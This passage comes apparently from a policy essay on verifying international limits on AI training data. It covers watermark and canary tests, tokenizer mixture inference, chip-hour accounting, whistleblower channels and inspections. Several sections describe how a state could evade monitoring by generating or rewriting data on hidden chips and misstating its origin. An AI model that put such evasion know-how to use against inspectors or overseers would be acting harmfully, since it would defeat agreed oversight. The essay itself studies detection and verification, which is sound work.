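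Using canaries as labels conflicts with using them as tests. Developers have to know the registered strings to remove the documents that contain them, but a test based on known strings would miss a prover that deleted the strings and kept the documents. An agency could register some strings and keep others secret until after training. Even secret canaries would miss a document if an ordinary cleaning program had stripped out its hidden code, and they cannot be added to copies that people already have.

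### Traces of a generator's watermark

A watermark can pass from synthetic text into a model that trains on it. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues showed this in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), using the scheme that divides a generator's vocabulary into green and red lists. They had a Llama 2 chat model generate roughly 100,000 instructions with answers, around 14 million tokens in total, once with the watermark and once without. They then fine-tuned another model, Llama-7B, on mixtures of the watermarked and unwatermarked text.

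Sander and colleagues gave the new model watermarked text and checked whether its prediction for each next token was green. Looking for green tokens in the model's own writing works poorly because the lists change with the preceding tokens, so the model learns to prefer green tokens only after sequences that were in its training data. A quarter of the vocabulary was green at any point, so a model that hadn't trained on watermarked text should pick green tokens about 25% of the time. They counted each distinct sequence only once, because repeats would exaggerate the evidence.

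When 5% of the fine-tuning data was watermarked, the test gave a result that would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times. The generator's owner doesn't need to know exactly which outputs the developer used. The result was about as strong when only 0.1% of the owner's recorded outputs had gone into the fine-tuning data. The test also works on a model that shows only its written answers, but it is much weaker there.

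Watermark detection could help enforce a rule on approved generators, because it gives better evidence of distillation than a similarity in style between two models. It might work for small datasets too. The thousand reasoning traces that improved Qwen2.5 all came from one model and contained over six times as many tokens as the watermarked part of the 5% mixture, which had roughly 700,000. However, a watermark would be fainter in mathematics than in ordinary prose.

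Like any watermark test, this one misses training data from generators that add no watermark. A positive result doesn't show intent, because an honest developer could have scraped watermarked chatbot text from the web. The accused state would also want assurance that nobody had picked the key after training to fit the model. The generator's owner could provide it by giving inspectors a hash of the key before training began.

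Writers can also mark their own text. *LexiMark* (2025) replaces some words in a document before publication so that a later membership test works better. On fine-tuned models, where traces are usually easier to find, the test needed as few as six records used in training and six unused ones to get a result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time.

### What a tokenizer reveals

All of these tests require the inspector to start with a particular text, string or key. Mixture inference requires only the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

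Most developers build their tokenizers with byte-pair encoding. The software starts with single bytes, which for English are mostly single letters. It finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, merges it into a new token, and repeats this many thousands of times. The finished tokenizer lists these merges in the order they were made. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) shows how to infer the proportions of languages and code in the sample from that order.

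Take an invented example with only English prose and code. Suppose "t" followed by "h" makes up 3% of pairs in prose and 0.1% in code, while two spaces in a row make up 0.2% in prose and 4% in code. If the tokenizer merged the two spaces first, they must have been the more common pair in the whole sample. Where c is the share of code:

0.2(1 − c) + 4c > 3(1 − c) + 0.1c

This is true only if c is more than about 42%. Every later merge adds similar conditions, which together leave a narrow range of possible proportions.

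The method recovered the proportions with high precision on tokenizers built from known mixtures. When applied to commercial models in 2024, it estimated that GPT-4o's tokenizer was trained on 39% non-English data, and that the GPT-3.5 and Claude tokenizers were trained on about 60% code.

These estimates describe the tokenizer's data, which may differ greatly from the model's. A developer has to finish the tokenizer before training the model, can build it from a separate sample, and may reuse an old tokenizer. Llama 3's tokenizer, for example, extends the one from GPT-3.5, so many of its merges reflect another company's data. If a prover subject to the 5% code rule had a tokenizer built from 60% code, inspectors should ask why, but there could be an innocent explanation. The method is also little help in checking compliance with a cap on synthetic text, because human and AI-written English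 probably share most of their common letter pairs.

### Which rules could these tests help enforce?

Most of these methods can only confirm what inspectors already suspect. None of them can measure how much of a whole corpus is synthetic or show that a developer improved its data. Inspectors would have to rely on capability tests for evidence of improved data.

| Method | Question it answers | What the inspector needs | Strength of the evidence | Rule it could help enforce |
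|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Did the model train on this document? | Token probabilities, the document, and comparable unused documents | Weak for most pre-training text; better for fine-tuning data and worked mathematics; uncertain false positive rate | Restricted domain, as a reason to investigate |
| Word-for-word reproduction | Can the model repeat this passage? | The passage and the ability to query the model | Strong if it succeeds, but it rarely does | Restricted domain; dataset reporting |
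| Dataset inference | Did the model train on this collection? | Token probabilities, about 1,000 passages, and unused ones from the same source | Moderate; strong if the owner withheld documents at random | Restricted domain; dataset reporting |
| Random canaries | Did the model train on pages containing these strings? | Token probabilities, and strings planted before the developer collected the data | Strong, with a known false positive rate; a negative result means little | Restricted domain; removal of registered documents |
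| Watermark traces | Did the model train on this generator's output? | The watermark key, watermarked text and, ideally, token probabilities | Strong for fine-tuning; a negative result means little | Approved generators |
| Mixture inference | How much code, and which languages, did the tokenizer's data contain? | The tokenizer's list of merges | Precise about the tokenizer's data, weak about the model's | Restricted domain, such as the 5% code rule |

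## What if the violation happens outside the declared data and sites?

The methods described above all start with something inspectors can examine, such as a corpus, a training transcript or a finished model. If a state trains a model at a secret site, inspectors have none of these. A state could also do only the data work in secret. It would select, rewrite or generate text on hidden chips, then use the result in a declared training run and lie about where it came from. The corpus would match its hash and the model would have trained on it, so inspectors who checked the transcript would find nothing wrong.

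### How little hardware secret data work needs

The estimate that eight H100s were enough for about half of recent algorithmic innovations comes from Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), which catalogues 36 pre-training methods. Only four of the 36 concern data, and two of those are ways to split text into tokens. The third removes duplicate lines, which researchers tested with the capacity of about two H100s. The fourth uses high-quality data at the end of training, and Barnett gives no hardware figure for it. None of the 36 involves synthetic data, so the study doesn't show what share of data improvements a small team could develop. It also counts only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts.

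Some data research takes much more compute. The whole DataDecide project would have occupied sixteen H100s for nearly six years, although a single comparison of two corpora takes only an afternoon.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. That is twice the hardware in Barnett's example. An 8-billion-parameter generator needs about 1.6 × 10^10 operations per token, so 16 H100s running at a tenth of their training speed would generate about 60 billion tokens a week, or 3 trillion a year.

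The text would also be easy to move. At four bytes per token, a corpus of 17 trillion tokens takes up 68 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard disks. Baker and colleagues compare the resources that go into AI and choose to account for chips, partly because stored data takes up so little physical space.

### Why inspecting large runs still helps

Scher argues that inspectors can limit the damage from secret research without finding it. Sixteen H100s would need two years for a training run of 10^24 operations, so researchers on a small secret project would want to use a large cluster, and most large clusters would be monitored. Inspectors there would review the training code for undeclared methods. Researchers would also need bigger tests to find out which ideas are worth using, because many that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and bigger tests are easier to detect.

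This doesn't help if a state has a secret site large enough for both the research and the training. It also works better for algorithms than for data. A new training algorithm has to be in the code that runs on the monitored chips, whereas a new way of selecting or rewriting text can stay on hidden chips. Only the finished text reaches the inspectors, who would have to notice that its stated origin was false. If the agreement allowed only listed corpora, they could instead check the text's hash against the list.

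The argument does not apply to small datasets. A secret project could repeat the 26-minute fine-tuning on a thousand reasoning examples without using a monitored cluster.

### Matching chip-hours to declared work

At known sites, inspectors could look for hidden work through compute accounting. They would measure how long the chips were active, for example with electricity meters on the servers, and check whether the declared work explains nearly all of that time. Baker and colleagues give a formula for one version:

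chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (a chip's maximum operations per hour × efficiency)

Efficiency is the fraction of the maximum that the chip achieves in practice. The declared work should include generating synthetic data, even though the draft agreement's training thresholds would probably leave it out.

Suppose a site has 1,000 H100s that run continuously for 30 days. Each can perform at most 2 × 10^15 operations per second. Assume the chips run at 50% efficiency in training and 5% in generating text, and that inspectors have already confirmed the hours spent serving customers and testing.

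| Use of the chips | Amount of work | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Declared training run | 9 × 10^23 operations | 250,000 |
| Declared synthetic data from an 8-billion-parameter model | 2 trillion tokens | 89,000 |
| Customers and testing | Already confirmed | 300,000 |
| Unexplained | | 81,000 |
| Total | 1,000 chips for 30 days | 720,000 |

The unexplained time is 11% of the total. In that time, the chips could have produced another 1.8 trillion tokens with the same generator, nearly doubling the amount of synthetic data.

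The gap could also have an innocent explanation. Training may have run at 40% efficiency instead of 50%, which would have taken 312,500 chip-hours and left about 19,000 unexplained, or less than 3%. Real efficiency ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming that developers are highly efficient, so that an efficient developer can't hide spare chip time, and helping less efficient ones reach that standard. Inspectors could also estimate the number of operations from power use, or compare each job's pattern of power use with what they would expect.

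Readings such as power and temperature can at least show what kind of work a chip was doing. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used them to tell training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, without seeing the data. But their classifier would put synthetic data generation in the same category as answering customers' questions.

The method is too coarse to detect small violations. Even the 19,000 chip-hours left after the correction would be enough to generate about 420 billion tokens, and the fine-tuning on a thousand examples took only seven chip-hours. Inspectors also have to replay samples of the declared work, because a prover could exaggerate how much computation it needed.

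None of this covers unknown sites. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests monitoring heat, electricity use, chip imports and payments, any of which might reveal a large site. A room with sixteen chips would produce very little for these methods to detect.

### What data staff would know

The other way to learn about hidden work is from people, and large AI projects involve hundreds of them. By Baker and colleagues' count, OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 to Gemini.

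An employee can help inspectors without knowing about a violation. If a developer declares 5 trillion tokens of its own web scrapes, but the engineer who ran the scraper remembers collecting 3 trillion, the other 2 trillion came from somewhere else. The person who generated the synthetic data knows which model produced it, and someone in purchasing knows whether the company paid the supposed seller of a dataset. Data centre staff might notice unexplained work on the chips, but they would have no reason to know where a folder of text came from.

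Baker and colleagues suggest giving such people regular opportunities to talk. All the relevant employees would visit an office that the verifier had secured, and every visit would last the same time, so that a longer visit couldn't give away a whistleblower. Each employee would check the declarations about their own work on a computer whose screen neither side's representatives could see. The two sides would agree beforehand on what employees may disclose.

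Financial regulators have shown that rewards can bring in valuable reports. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which three people shared $83 million for revealing that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. To discourage false accusations, the verifier could pay only after confirming a report independently. Scher adds that offers of asylum could include the whistleblower's family.

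These precedents come mostly from companies breaking their own country's laws. An employee who exposes a secret state project may face a charge of treason, and the state can choose a few loyal people and watch them closely. A large rewriting project would probably need engineers, managers and suppliers, but one person could prepare a thousand examples. AI systems are also taking over more of the work, which leaves fewer people who could report a violation. Baker and colleagues mention training AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them, though the developer could remove that training.

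### Interviews and resident auditors

Someone who does not intend to report a violation may still reveal it in an interview. People who say they built a dataset together should roughly agree on when they did it, what software they used and what went wrong. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that the interviewee's own country could oversee the conversation to prevent misconduct.

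He also suggests researching lie detection as an extra layer of screening, though he notes that scientists haven't established that polygraphs are reliable for this. Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them. Their caution seems right, since a repressive government could use the same machine on its critics without confirming the results, which inspectors would have to do.

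Auditors who work at a company full time would learn more than auditors who only visit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Rival states have also accepted resident inspectors. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari describe in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

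Auditors couldn't just watch the gate, as they could for missiles that move by truck, because a small dataset fits in a pocket. They would have to work alongside the data team, see new datasets arrive and ask who made them. That takes specialists, who are expensive. International nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, whereas a senior engineer at a frontier AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

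A cheaper option is to have at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no forbidden work is happening. American law already requires chief executives to certify their companies' accounts, with criminal penalties for lying. Scher expects such statements to be ineffective against a highly competent adversary, although each false signature would involve another person who might reveal the violation.

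### Intelligence and short-notice inspections

Intelligence agencies can look for secret projects without the suspect's permission. They might learn that a company with no declared AI work has rented chips or hired data engineers. Agencies have done similar work on nuclear weapons, and Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national governments. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START explicitly allow states to monitor one another in this way and forbid interference. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found such clauses against interference only in the two-state agreements in their database of 33 treaties, so including one in an AI treaty among more states would be new. Other countries may also doubt evidence that an agency can't fully show them.

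A state that suspects a violation could request an inspection at short notice. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request one at any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that states tend not to make such requests when a great power backs the suspected state. They propose inspections that start automatically when monitoring finds an anomaly in chip use, so no government has to make the accusation.

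In the worked example, the unexplained 11% might trigger a visit. But slow software could explain most of it, so the agreement should probably require a request for clarification first. Baker and colleagues describe further steps, starting with a closer investigation of the suspicious activity, then more intrusive checks and, in extreme cases, a temporary shutdown of the chips.

Speed matters more in inspections for data than for weapons, since someone can delete a dataset before the inspectors arrive. Inspectors might do better to look for related records, such as notes, instructions to a generator or payments to a data seller, which they could still find after the dataset has gone. Scher points out that researchers usually write down their ideas and experiments, which leaves a paper trail.

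### How these powers could be abused

A government could use the same powers against its critics, competitors or inconvenient scientists. Scher warns of political repression, excessive surveillance, leaks and the suppression of legitimate research. Some of the measures he lists are very intrusive, including monitoring software on researchers' work devices, secure offices where personal phones aren't allowed, and official review of papers before publication. Interviews and audits could also reveal how a developer prepares its data, which would be useful to a rival. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement could expose sensitive information and create some pathways to authoritarianism, but they consider the alternative more dangerous.

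Violations outside declared sites are even harder to find under data rules, because useful data work needs so little equipment. A government that tried to find all such work would have to search universities, small companies and people's homes, where nearly everyone cleaning or generating text would be doing something harmless.

Scher's main safeguard is to automate the reviews, so that people see the material only when necessary. For searches, he suggests approval by an international judge accepted by the host country. Baker and colleagues propose protecting secrets with the same technology that lets inspectors test a corpus confidentially, and letting both sides examine monitoring devices before installation. They also suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. That would make it harder for one state to abuse its power, but an ally of the violator could block a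 justified response.

Baker and colleagues' broadest safeguard is to monitor only projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. They say this could be seen as an advantage because it limits government overreach, but they acknowledge that smaller projects may also be dangerous. An agreement with that limit would not cover a university using sixteen chips, or a secret project using sixteen chips to make synthetic data.
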